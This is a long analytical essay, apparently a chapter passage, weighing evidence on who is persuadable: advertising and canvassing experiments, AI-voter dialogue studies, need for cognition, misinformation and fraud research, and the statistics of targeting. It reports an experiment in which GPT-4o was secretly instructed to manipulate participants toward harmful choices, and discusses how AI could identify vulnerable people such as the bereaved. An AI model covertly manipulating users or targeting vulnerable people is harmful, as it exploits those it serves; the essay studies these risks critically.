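*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) describes 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. The campaign advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

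The researchers found little sign that any group responded much more than these small averages. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people inside and outside battleground states. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but that match between message and audience doesn't make them more persuadable in general.

The experiments also show the danger of selective reporting. Coppock and colleagues imagine that journals had published only the statistically significant results on opinions of candidates. Readers would have seen one large success in October and three backfires, including a large one in May, and theorists could have invented reasons why those advertisements worked or failed. Across all 59 results, the variation is hardly more than chance would produce. An AI system that reports only its most striking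 groups misleads readers in much the same way.

However, the variation is small only in absolute terms. Coppock and colleagues estimated that the real effects on opinions of a candidate varied across combinations of advertisement, party and type of state with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, about three times the average effect. This figure mixes differences between advertisements with differences between audiences, so it neither shows nor rules out that some kinds of voter are consistently easier to persuade. The researchers also didn't measure personality, need for cognition or interest in politics, so their results don't contradict most of the Talk2AI profile.

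Conversations with an AI have larger effects than advertisements, which makes differences easier to see. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,306 American, 1,530 Canadian and 2,118 Polish voters to talk to an AI that argued for one of two rival candidates. On a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates, the two groups of Americans ended up about 3 points apart. The gap was about 10 points in Canada and Poland, where the standard version of the AI was free to use facts and evidence.

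To find responsive groups, Lin and colleagues used a causal forest, which resembles a random forest but splits people where the effect of a treatment differs. They then estimated the effect in each group using participants they had held back from the search. The study's published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, reports no evidence that gender, education or race changed the effect, and some evidence that older people were persuaded less. It also reports that politically involved people were consistently persuaded less and people who trust AI were persuaded more.

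Trust in AI is therefore the best-supported part of the Talk2AI profile, because it also predicts larger effects when researchers randomise the message and measure trust beforehand. But the AI still had a significant effect on people with little trust in it, which is direct evidence against the "only" in the Talk2AI title. In Canada the most informative characteristic was trust in AI, while in Poland it was age, so a finding from one country may not apply in another.

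These results came from an exploratory search. A referee objected that Lin and colleagues were presenting them as predictions, so the researchers labelled the results post hoc. For their planned analyses, they added q-values, which estimate the share of false positives among results at least as strong as a given one.

One group difference was no longer significant after the correction. In a separate Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelics, an AI arguing in favour moved strong opponents by about 15 points, while an AI arguing against moved strong supporters by about 6. That gap is as large as the original one between bereaved shoppers and everyone else, but with 99 people in one group and 209 in the other, its standard error works out at nearly 5 points. The p-value was below 0.05 but the q-value was not, so the researchers deleted a sentence about what the difference might mean.

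Some groups may also look hard to persuade because they started at or near the top of the scale. Among Trump supporters who were less than 100% sure they would vote, those who talked to the pro-Trump AI ended up about 4 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the pro-Harris AI. Among supporters who started at 100%, the difference was 0.8 points. Nobody can go above 100%, so the smaller difference is weak evidence of how persuadable they are. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the pattern could be different when people don't know.

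### How individuals can differ when groups do not

Individuals can differ a lot in how persuadable they are even when group averages are similar. Suppose a message moves one person in ten by 30 points and has no effect on anyone else, so the average effect is 3 points. If it moves 11% of women and 9% of men, the average effect is 3.3 points for women and 2.7 for men, a difference of 0.6 points, compared with 30 points between a person it moves and one it doesn't.

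With a standard deviation of 25 points in people's answers, an experiment would need about 218,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between men and women. Detecting it would be of little use, because contacting only women would shift answers by 3.3 points per person instead of 3. Someone who could recognise the movable tenth and contacted only them would shift answers by 30 points per person.

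The experiments on advertisements and voters are strong evidence that party, gender and education are poor ways to recognise more persuadable people. GPT-4's failure to predict differences between men and women or between parties fits with this. But a characteristic that nobody measured could still identify them. An AI system with access to whole conversations can search far more characteristics, so it might succeed where a survey with a dozen questions failed, but it also has far more chances to find a pattern that is only due to luck.

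A single experiment can't show how many people a recommendation persuaded. Suppose 32 in 100 bereaved users buy with the recommendation and 20 in 100 buy without it. The recommendation may have won over 12 and put off nobody, or won over 20 and put off 8, and the data would be the same either way.

Talk2AI found hints of large individual differences. Measured factors explained 17% of the variation in reported change, but adding a separate baseline for each participant raised this to 55%. Some people consistently reported more change than their age, personality and trust in LLMs would predict. They may really be more persuadable, or they may just tend to choose high values on rating scales. To tell which, a study would have to follow the same people over many occasions, try to persuade them on a randomly chosen subset, and measure their opinions or behaviour every time.

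## What psychology says about who is susceptible

The company with the bereaved shoppers could repeat its experiment every month, get the same result each time, and still not know whether bereaved people would respond more than others to a charity's appeal, to a human salesperson, or to the same recommendation a year later. Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, because a characteristic that makes people easier to persuade in one experiment often makes no difference in the next, or makes them harder to persuade. Their theories suggest when a finding won't carry over to a new setting, though they can't prove that it will.

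### Receiving a message and yielding to it

In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that persuasion takes two steps. A person must first receive the message, by paying attention to it and understanding it, and then yield to it. The probability that a message persuades someone is the probability that they receive it multiplied by the probability that they yield once they have received it.

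One trait can raise the first probability and lower the second. Intelligent people, for example, may follow a complicated argument more easily but also find more holes in it. Suppose a trait $x$ runs from 0 to 1, reception has probability $x$, and yielding has probability $1-x$. The probability of persuasion is then

$$x(1-x),$$

which is 0.16 for someone at 0.2, 0.25 for someone at 0.5 and 0.09 for someone at 0.9. A study that compared people at 0.2 and 0.5 would report that the trait makes people more persuadable. A study that compared people at 0.5 and 0.9 would report the opposite, and both would be right.

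The pattern also depends on the message. If nearly everyone can follow it, the trait mostly affects yielding, and if it is very hard to argue with, the trait mostly affects reception. The formulas below are invented to illustrate this.

| Message | Reception | Yielding | Persuasion at $x=0.2$ | at $x=0.5$ | at $x=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $x$ | $1-x$ | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Easy to follow | $0.8+0.2x$ | $1-x$ | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
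| Hard to argue with | $x$ | $1-0.2x$ | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

An AI system would report that people low in the trait are persuadable if it searched records of easy messages, and that people high in the trait are persuadable if it searched records of difficult but compelling ones. Grief could also have opposite effects depending on the message, because it may reduce both concentration and resistance. A bereaved shopper might be unusually easy to persuade with a simple claim like "this kettle is good" but unusually hard to persuade with a long comparison of pension plans.

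Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested McGuire's account in a 1992 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier experiments on self-esteem and intelligence. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem, as the account predicts. Those with low self-esteem seemed to have trouble taking in the message, while those with high self-esteem seemed reluctant to yield. Less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent people, with no peak in the middle. This still fits the account if most of the experiments used messages that almost anyone could follow.

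That flexibility is also a weakness, because an account that can explain a peak, a fall or a rise after the fact doesn't predict much unless someone measures reception separately. Anyone with a persuadability finding can measure reception fairly easily by asking a sample of recipients what the message said. If the persuadable group remembers it better than other people do, the finding probably won't hold for a message that everybody understands.

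### Need for cognition and the strength of the argument

A later theory focuses on how much people think about a message. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, suggested that there are two basic routes to persuasion: a central route, in which people think carefully about the arguments, and a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as who is speaking. This became the elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments, which people do more when they have both the motivation and the ability.

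In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students a magazine advertisement with either strong or weak arguments, endorsed by either sports celebrities or ordinary people. Some students had a reason to care about the product because they expected to choose one like it soon. The quality of the arguments made more difference to these students, while the celebrities made more difference to the others.

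People high in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking whatever the subject, ought to be more sensitive to argument quality. Macmillan's *Need for Cognition* summarises the classic 1983 experiment, in which students read a proposal for a compulsory comprehensive exam. Those high in need for cognition liked the proposal more when the arguments for it were strong than when they were weak. Those low in it were less sensitive to the difference.

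Need for cognition can raise or lower persuadability, depending on the strength of the argument. Suppose a strong argument moves people high in the trait by 8 points and people low in it by 5, while a weak argument moves them by 0 and 3. A study that used only strong arguments would find that people who like thinking are more persuadable, and one that used only weak arguments would find the opposite. A search of records with equal numbers of both would find no difference, because each group would move by 4 points on average. LLMs are good at producing arguments that seem strong, which may be why Talk2AI participants with a high need for cognition reported more change.

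The effect is smaller than the textbooks suggest. Many Labs 3, a project that repeated well-known experiments at many universities, ran the 1983 study again with 2,365 people. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but the size of that gap didn't reliably depend on people's need for cognition. Defenders of the original finding replied that the replication hadn't followed the best procedure, and they tested a revised one. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) ran that procedure with 1,219 people in nine places. This time the effect appeared, but it accounted for only about 2.4% of the variation left unexplained by the other factors in the analysis. They couldn't confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the earlier one.

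*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) explains that Petty and Cacioppo call an argument strong if people who think about it have mostly favourable thoughts. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this definition makes the central prediction hard to refute. If careful thinkers didn't prefer the strong arguments, a researcher could conclude that the arguments weren't really strong. A strong argument in this sense also doesn't have to be true, so people who enjoy thinking may have little protection against a false claim that stands up to a few minutes' thought.

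The model also predicts that people who think harder change their minds more durably. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes research led by Brigham Young University political scientist Lisa Argyle, who used AI to test whether active engagement makes political messages more effective. Conversations that got people to engage with an argument did little better than a single generic message. This result counts against the assumption that more thought always means more persuasion, but the research didn't test whether need for cognition makes a difference.

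### Telling true from false and being ready to believe

Research on misinformation offers a different way to separate kinds of susceptibility. Suppose Ana believes 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, while Ben believes 60% of true headlines and 20% of false ones. Ana looks twice as susceptible because she believes twice as many false headlines, but she also believes more of the true ones.

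Signal detection theory, a method first developed for tasks like spotting aircraft on radar, separates the two things. The ability to tell true from false is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of true headlines a person calls true, $F$ is the share of false ones, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Ana and Ben both score about 1.1, so they are equally good at telling true from false. Ana is just readier to believe.

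*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) is the best synthesis of this research. It pooled the raw data from 31 US studies, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about headlines. People judged about 68% of headlines correctly, with an average ability score of 1.19 and no overall tendency to say "true" or "false". The table gives the coefficient for each factor. A positive coefficient means greater ability in the first column and greater readiness to judge headlines true in the second.

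| Factor | Ability to tell true from false | Readiness to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Older age | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| More analytical thinking | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Republican rather than Democrat | −0.42 | 0.12 |
| More education | no clear effect | 0.10 |
| Female rather than male | no clear effect | −0.07 |
| Headline fits the reader's politics | no clear effect | 0.29 |
| Headline feels familiar | no clear effect | 1.03 |

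Older people were better at recognising false headlines, although earlier studies had found that they share more misinformation. Being able to recognise a false headline evidently doesn't stop people from sharing it. Older people who take part in online studies are also probably more comfortable using the internet than others their age.

Familiarity with a headline had by far the largest coefficient, though only six studies measured it. Familiarity and political fit both depend on the pairing of reader and headline, so neither is a trait of the reader. People who scored high on analytical thinking were the best at telling true headlines from false ones, but they were also somewhat more inclined to believe headlines that suited their side.

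The platform participants were recruited through mattered more than their age. People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored 0.6 higher on ability than people recruited through Lucid, another survey platform. A company that finds a persuadable group among its own users should expect similar differences between its users and everyone else.

These studies don't measure persuadability directly, because nobody compared what people believed before and after seeing a headline. Participants also saw about as many false headlines as true ones, which isn't what people see online. The distinction is still useful to someone trying to protect people, though. Sultan and colleagues cite research showing that one intervention that seemed to make people better at spotting misinformation had only made them more likely to call any headline false. Customers who learned to distrust everything would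 be safer from fraudsters, but they would also ignore their bank's warnings.

### Who falls for fraud

Fraud is closer to what an exploiter would do with a persuadability finding, but the evidence about its victims is weaker. Most of it comes from surveys that ask people whether anyone has defrauded them.

A 2014 research review by the psychologists Michael Ross, Igor Grossmann and Emily Schryer found no compelling evidence that consumer fraud affects older adults disproportionately, contrary to common belief. Cognitive decline is probably a better predictor than age. In a study published in 2019, Patricia Boyle and colleagues followed 935 older people without dementia for about six years. Each point lower on a scale of scam awareness was associated with about 1.6 times the risk of developing Alzheimer's dementia. This suggests that judgement about scams may begin to fail before doctors can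 diagnose anything, but the scale was based on questions about habits and beliefs, not money lost.

Lonely or depressed people also seem more susceptible to fraud. Peter Lichtenberg and colleagues (2013) used a US survey of about 4,400 older adults, 4.5% of whom said they had been defrauded in the previous five years. The rate was 14% among those who were both the most depressed and the least satisfied with their social lives, and 4.1% among the rest. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2011 fraud survey, people who had been through a serious setback in the past two years, such as a divorce, a lost job or the death of someone close, were more than two and a half times as likely as others to say they had been defrauded.

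This last figure sounds like strong support for the finding about bereaved shoppers, but it isn't. The probability that someone becomes a victim is

$$P(\text{contact}) \times P(\text{persuasion} \mid \text{contact}),$$

and a survey of victims measures only the product. Fraudsters can read obituaries. If they contact bereaved people two and a half times as often as others and persuade the same share of each group, the survey will show exactly this ratio although the bereaved are no more persuadable. Lonely people may likewise answer more calls from strangers.

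Self-report can also undercount victims, because some don't know they were cheated and others are ashamed to say so. When AARP, a US organisation for older people, interviewed known victims in 2011, those aged 55 and over were less likely than younger ones to acknowledge the fraud. Surveys could therefore miss a real difference between age groups.

Researchers can avoid both problems by running a harmless fake scam. Lei Yu and colleagues (2023) contacted 644 older people, whose average age was about 85, in the name of an invented government agency. About 69% didn't engage, 15% engaged but raised doubts, and 16% engaged without scepticism. Everyone received the same approach, so differences in how often fraudsters contact people can't explain the result. But the study had no younger participants and didn't vary the message, so it can't show whether age raises persuadability or whether the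 same people would fall for a fake romance or a fake investment.

### When the persuader is an AI

Some susceptibility factors concern people's attitudes toward the persuader. Trust in AI is the best supported of these, because voters who trusted AI more changed their views more in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. It might not predict anything about how people respond to a human canvasser.

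*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants who thought they were chatting with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who thought they were chatting with a person. In both cases, an LLM wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial view on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening.

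In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed, so arguing with it seemed pointless. The experiments are good evidence that the label itself matters, because everything else was the same. They are weaker evidence that people were persuaded more because they argued back less, since the researchers randomly assigned the label but not the amount of arguing.

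Other researchers have proposed different explanations. In a study by Tormala and Lu, people were more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI had written them, because they saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading (Stanford University, 2025). In a 2025 debate experiment reported by Reason, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. The researchers speculated that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. But the participants were guessing what their opponent was, so the causation could run the other way, with unusually good arguments leading people to conclude that a machine had made them.

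The effect isn't universal. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conversations with an AI weakened people's conspiracy beliefs whether or not they knew it was an AI. The difference may be because a question about exercise is a matter of taste, so a person can easily keep arguing, while a conspiracy theory depends on factual claims that the AI can rebut. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

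*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the situation that worries people. Its 233 participants each considered three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

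The researchers assigned each participant to one of three versions of the model. One tried to help. Another secretly tried to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same secret aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. All three had the participant's personality scores.

In the emotional decisions, people shifted to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful version, 42.3% with the manipulative one, and 41.5% with the one given the list of tactics. For purchases, the figures were 28.3%, 61.4% and 59.6%, although the paper's abstract gives the first two as 35.8% and 62.3%. Either way, the manipulation had a large effect on these hypothetical choices, and adding the list of tactics didn't increase the rate of harmful shifts.

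Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions, because 49.4% of all financial cases ended in a harmful shift, against 32.2% of emotional ones. But those totals include people who talked to the helpful version. The relevant measure of persuadability is how much manipulation increased the rate of harmful shifts. For the version without the list, the increase was 29.5 points in emotional decisions. In financial decisions it was 33.1 points by the figures in the results section, or 26.5 by those in the abstract. Which kind of decision was more vulnerable therefore depends on which of the paper's figures are used, and with about 116 cases in each condition, the standard error of the comparison is at least 8 points.

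The evidence about which people were most susceptible is weaker still. In the financial decisions, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts ($p=0.03$), and people with more trust in AI may have too ($p=0.09$). The statistical model has a term for each characteristic but none for how a characteristic changes the effect of manipulation, so it can show that people with low self-esteem made worse choices across all three versions, including the helpful one, but not that manipulation affected them more.

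The researchers considered about 18 characteristics in each of the two kinds of decision, so chance alone would produce about two results with a p-value below 0.05. One of the two results they highlight is that people with stronger normative commitment, a tendency to feel bound by social obligations, made better choices in the emotional decisions ($p=0.008$). That result would not survive a Bonferroni correction for 18 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.003.

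To protect participants, the researchers excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness. This was ethically right, but it removed many of the people an exploiter or a protector would most want to know about. Persuadability research often leaves such people out, while a company's own records include them.

### Traits, states and topics

Of the factors above, need for cognition, analytical thinking and intelligence are the clearest lasting traits. Self-esteem is also fairly stable in adults, though it can vary from week to week. A single measurement of these traits could be used for years, but the direction of their effect depends on the message, so findings about them need testing with both strong and weak arguments, and with both easy and difficult ones. Age is also a lasting characteristic, but it seems to be a proxy for other factors. Older people did better with headlines, and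 Lin and colleagues found some evidence that AI persuaded them less, but cognitive decline, which becomes more common with age, probably makes people easier to defraud. Cognitive decline usually gets worse, so it is neither a fixed trait nor a passing state.

Grief, loneliness and hurry are temporary states, although loneliness can last for years. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports an experiment in which people who had to decide quickly were worse at telling true headlines from false ones but no more likely to believe headlines overall. Almost anyone can be in a hurry, so a finding about hurried people is more about when people are susceptible than about who is.

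Expecting a persuasive attempt is another state that can make people more or less susceptible. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, explain that a warning can increase resistance if it motivates people to protect their existing views. But if people expect the message to be very persuasive, they may move towards it before hearing it, because agreeing early hurts their self-esteem less than giving in later. A bank that warns vulnerable customers about a clever fraudster should therefore check that the warning makes them more resistant.

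Other factors are specific to a topic. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, found that people were harder to persuade about issues tied to their lasting values. When an issue affected their practical interests instead, strong arguments persuaded them more and, less consistently, weak ones persuaded them less. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* cites a study in which a bias towards believing claims against COVID-19 vaccines predicted susceptibility to misinformation about the vaccines better than the general ability to tell true from false. Someone with that bias may still be sceptical about other topics, such as investments.

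Trust in AI doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because it concerns one kind of persuader and may change as people gain experience with AI. Results about persuaders also generalize poorly. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), about 76% of the variation among 12 comparisons of LLMs with human persuaders reflected real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. The models were old, and the meta-analysis had too few studies to identify which differences mattered, but it gives little reason to expect that one assistant's results will hold for another.

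The bereaved shoppers seem to be in a passing state, but it isn't clear from "recently bereaved" how long it lasts. The company could find out by comparing the recommendation's effect one month, six months and a year after a loss. It could also compare the effect for products that a death makes necessary, such as funeral clothes, with the effect for unrelated products. If the extra effect appears only for the first kind, bereavement probably changes what people need rather than how easily an assistant can persuade them.

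## Measuring the gain from choosing whom to contact

Suppose the company is right that recently bereaved users respond more to a recommendation. This finding helps someone choose whom to contact only if the people they choose respond more than the people they would have contacted anyway. That difference is the gain from selection, and it can be small even when the finding is true.

To measure the gain, a persuader needs two lists of people, one made using the finding and one made without it. The persuader contacts a random half of each list and leaves the other half alone. The difference in outcomes between the halves is the effect of contact on that list, and the difference between the two lists' effects is the gain. Both lists need people who weren't in the data used to discover the finding, because a search tends to exaggerate effects in the data it searched.

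The second list should contain the people the persuader would contact without the finding, and persuaders rarely pick people at random. A swindler who already reads obituaries has a list of bereaved people, so learning that the bereaved are persuadable might add nothing to it.

### A list of bereaved shoppers

When the company repeated its experiment, the recommendation raised purchases by 8 percentage points among bereaved users and 3 points among everyone else. If a share $p$ of the people on a list are bereaved, 100 contacts produce

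$$8p + 3(1-p) = 3 + 5p$$

extra purchases.

| List | Share bereaved | Extra purchases per 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Random users | 2% | 3.1 |
| Rough list | 20% | 4.0 |
| Good list | 80% | 7.0 |
| Perfect list | 100% | 8.0 |

The rough list has ten times as many bereaved people as a random sample of the same size but produces only 29% more purchases, because four in five people on it respond like anybody else.

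Even the rough list requires a fairly accurate program. Suppose a program searches 100,000 users and correctly flags 1,600 of the 2,000 who are bereaved. If it also wrongly flags 6,400 of the other 98,000, or about 6.5%, then 20% of the people on its list are bereaved. To raise that share to 80%, the program could wrongly flag only 400 people, or about 0.4%.

The 5-point gap is uncertain and could plausibly be roughly 1.5 to 8.5 points. Contacting people on a perfect list might therefore produce about 1.5 to 8.3 more purchases per 100 contacts than contacting users at random.

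Small gains are also hard to verify. If about 20% of people buy without a recommendation, an experiment would need roughly 124,000 people on each list to have an 80% chance of detecting the rough list's gain of 0.9 points. It would need only about 4,200 on each to detect the perfect list's gain of 4.9 points. A reviewer should be sceptical of anyone who claims a modest gain based on a few thousand contacts.

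### Campaigns that chose their own targets

Election campaigns have tried to pick out persuadable voters for decades, and many field experiments have tested whether their efforts work. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) reviewed 40 of these experiments and added nine new ones. On average, campaign contact had about zero effect on which candidate people supported in US general elections. Based on the existing experiments close to election day, their best guess was that contact persuades about 1 voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was 1 in 175.

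Real campaigns chose whom to contact in these experiments, so this is already a result about selection. Whatever they had learned from polling and experience, it didn't let them pick people they could reliably persuade.

Kalla and Broockman ran their new studies with Working America, an organisation affiliated with the AFL-CIO, the US federation of labour unions. In the randomised studies, voters first answered a long online survey on many subjects, so that they would be less likely to connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then knocked on their doors. They gave a political pitch to some voters, chosen at random, and talked to the rest about something unrelated, such as where they got their news. Afterwards, the researchers surveyed the people in both groups who had answered the door.

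Comparing only people who answered the door keeps those who were out from diluting the result. In Veatch's interview *7 Questions with Joshua Kalla on Political Persuasion*, Kalla says the researchers' design cuts the cost of a canvassing experiment by 98%. Cheaper experiments make it easier for a campaign to look for persuadable groups, whether or not anyone publishes a finding about them.

The canvassers did persuade voters in some races. In a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where voters couldn't use party labels to choose between candidates, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. In Ohio in late summer 2016, they raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points, but this effect had disappeared by election day. Someone testing a list of persuadable voters therefore has to measure opinions both straight after the conversation and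 when people vote.

The average effect can also be zero because people moved in opposite directions. Suppose a message moves half of voters 4 points towards a candidate and the other half 4 points away. Contacting everyone produces no net gain, while contacting only the first half gains 4 points per person contacted. Selection is especially useful here because it avoids putting off the other half.

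### The exception in Ohio

Working America used early experiments to look for such groups. In North Carolina in 2016, its canvassers left flyers criticising the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to respond well to the flyer and white voters badly, which the organisation hadn't expected. It then took many white voters off its list, and a later survey found the same pattern closer to the election. But people may still have had the flyer at home when they answered the surveys, so its effect could have been weaker in the voting booth.

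The best-known result comes from Kalla and Broockman. Their *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters about Candidates* reports that experiments helped Working America gain 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than "blind targeting", which relied on polling, past experience and intuition. It gives a figure of 9.3 votes per 100 conversations for a Senate race in another state.

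They don't name the states, but the 5.6 probably comes from Ohio. An experiment that began there in August found that canvassing had changed support for Hillary Clinton by −0.03 points by election day. Working America then concentrated on the voters it estimated to be most persuadable, and the estimated effect rose to 2.75 points, a difference of 2.78. Kalla and Broockman point out that persuading someone to switch sides can count as two votes, because it also takes one from the opponent, and doubling 2.78 gives about 5.6. If that is the source of the number, the better list persuaded about three more people per 100 conversations, not six.

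The evidence that the new list worked is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide. Kalla and Broockman explain in the paper's online appendix that they surveyed a panel of 3,545 Ohio voters up to five times between early October and the day after the election. Canvassers tried to reach 389 of them and spoke to about 160 (41%). The researchers compared how those people's opinions changed after the visit with how other people's changed over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the right answer only if both groups' opinions would have changed in the same way without canvassing.

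That might not be true, because people who answer the door to a canvasser may differ from those who don't. The researchers checked whether the groups had already differed before the visits and found no clear sign that they had. But the standard errors in the Ohio check were more than twice as large as the effect, so a bias big enough to explain the result could easily have gone undetected.

During the same weeks, canvassers also had no list of voters chosen the old way, so the estimate of the gain has to rely on the August experiment, which was imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the new list's effect was 0.30 to 5.20 points, which excludes zero. But the standard error of the 2.78-point gain is about 2.4 points when the uncertainty in the August experiment is included, so the gain could well be due to chance.

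The result also didn't appear in North Carolina, where canvassing with the revised list had no detectable effect on the presidential race. Across the presidential and Senate races in both states, the average effect was about 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 1. Neither Senate race shows a gain close to 9.3 votes per 100 conversations, even with every switched vote counted twice, so the 9.3 figure is harder to assess.

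Kalla and Broockman say in their paper that the positive results may be flukes. They think unusual circumstances helped if the results are real. Donald Trump disagreed with his party on many issues, and the canvassers in Ohio talked about the economy, which the Clinton campaign's own messages had not emphasised. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Kalla and Broockman are more optimistic and estimate that the changed targeting won many thousands of votes. The paper's more cautious account fits the data better.

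Working America has continued to use this approach. Morrison (2023) writes in a letter to supporters that it ran 225 randomised trials before the 2022 elections to choose its messages and targets. Morrison reports that the most persuadable voters were usually people of colour, including those in cities, rather than the white suburban independents whom campaign professionals tend to favour. If this pattern has held across several elections, it is more useful to a campaign than a result from one race. But the letter gives no figures for the pattern, and the organisation depends on donors who want to hear that its work succeeds.

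Some of Working America's most impressive numbers measure the effect on the people it contacted, not the gain over contacting a different list. Morrison reports that persuasion efforts aimed at the organisation's members gained 6.9 votes per 100 contacts in three states in 2022, and a Working America press release gives a figure of about 8 per 100 conversations for its canvassing in 2018. Its members may also respond well because they already know and trust the organisation, in which case a rival contacting the same people wouldn't get the same result.

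The Ohio evidence suggests that experiments can sometimes find persuadable voters whom professionals would miss, with a gain of perhaps a few people per 100 conversations. Kalla and Broockman found no clear evidence of groups that stayed persuadable from one election to the next. If that is generally true, being able to run new experiments is more useful to a campaign than a published finding about who was persuadable last time.

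### What campaign records can predict

A campaign also has to recognise persuadable people in its records. Hersh (2015), in *Persuadable Voters in the Eyes of the Persuaders*, argues that US campaigns are much better at recognising their own supporters than persuadable voters. Public records in some states show who is likely to support a party, but no public or commercial records show who is persuadable. Political psychologists study persuadability by surveying people about, for example, how much they know about politics and whether their views on different issues pull them towards different parties, but campaigns don't have those answers for most voters. Hersh concludes that the people campaigns perceive as persuadable are a "very noisy approximation" of those who are.

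Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a pro-choice group working with Todd Rogers and David Nickerson got around this problem by surveying voters about abortion. The group then wrote to those who said they were pro-choice, many of whom didn't know that the Republican senator wasn't consistently pro-choice. The letters corrected this belief and shifted votes by about 4 points. Few campaigns could do the same on a large scale, because most voters don't answer surveys. The voters who received letters were persuadable because they lacked a relevant fact, which is different from having a weakness that someone can exploit.

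Users of an AI assistant may reveal information in conversation that the campaigns Hersh studied lacked, such as what the users know and which of their values conflict. The company would still have to test whether this information predicts how users respond to persuasion.

One advertising campaign shows how loosely people use the word "persuadable". In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues studied an $8.9 million effort by Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, to turn voters in five battleground states against Trump and towards Joe Biden in 2020. Acronym used statistical models to score each voter from 0 to 100 on support for Trump and likelihood of voting, then aimed its advertising at those who scored between 30 and 70 on support and between 20 and 80 on turnout. In July, it narrowed this group to people who scored below the median on either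 attention to politics or college education.

Acronym randomly assigned some voters to receive none of its advertisements. The analysis covered about 1.7 million people in the treatment group and 288,000 in the control group. Over eight months, people whom the advertising platforms could identify received an average of 754 advertisements, far more than in most experiments.

The advertising had no detectable effect on average turnout (−0.06 percentage points, standard error 0.12). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people with Trump support scores of 30 to 40, who leaned towards Biden, and fell by 0.3 points among those with scores of 60 to 70, who leaned towards Trump. The difference of 0.7 points had a p-value of 0.036. It is weaker evidence than a comparison planned from the start, because the researchers decided to compare people by Trump support after seeing data on early voting, though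 before seeing the final turnout. Differences by age, gender and race were small and not statistically significant, which fits the earlier evidence that such groups respond alike.

These results don't show whether Acronym had found persuadable people. The ballot is secret, and the researchers had no data on whom people voted for. They also didn't compare the chosen voters with people outside the group. A middling score for Trump support may mean that someone is torn between the candidates, or only that the model can't predict which one they prefer. The experiment does suggest that predicted party preference, which Hersh says campaigns can estimate fairly well, is somewhat useful for selection when the aim is to change turnout. Even then, the advertising raised turnout among those who leaned towards Biden by only about four voters per thousand.

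### What a weak predictor is worth

The bereaved shoppers are a distinct group, but persuadability may vary gradually from person to person. Suppose a message moves people by an average of 3 points on a 100-point opinion scale, and individual effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. An AI system predicts the effect on each person, and its predictions explain 10% of the variance.

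The predictions then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.10}$, or about 0.32 points. The top tenth of a normal curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the tenth of people with the highest predictions move by an average of

$$3 + 1.755 \times \sqrt{0.10} \times 1 \approx 3.6 \text{ points}.$$

The persuader gains about half a point per person by skipping nine people in ten. The next table shows the average effect on the top tenth when predictors are better and when effects vary more between people.

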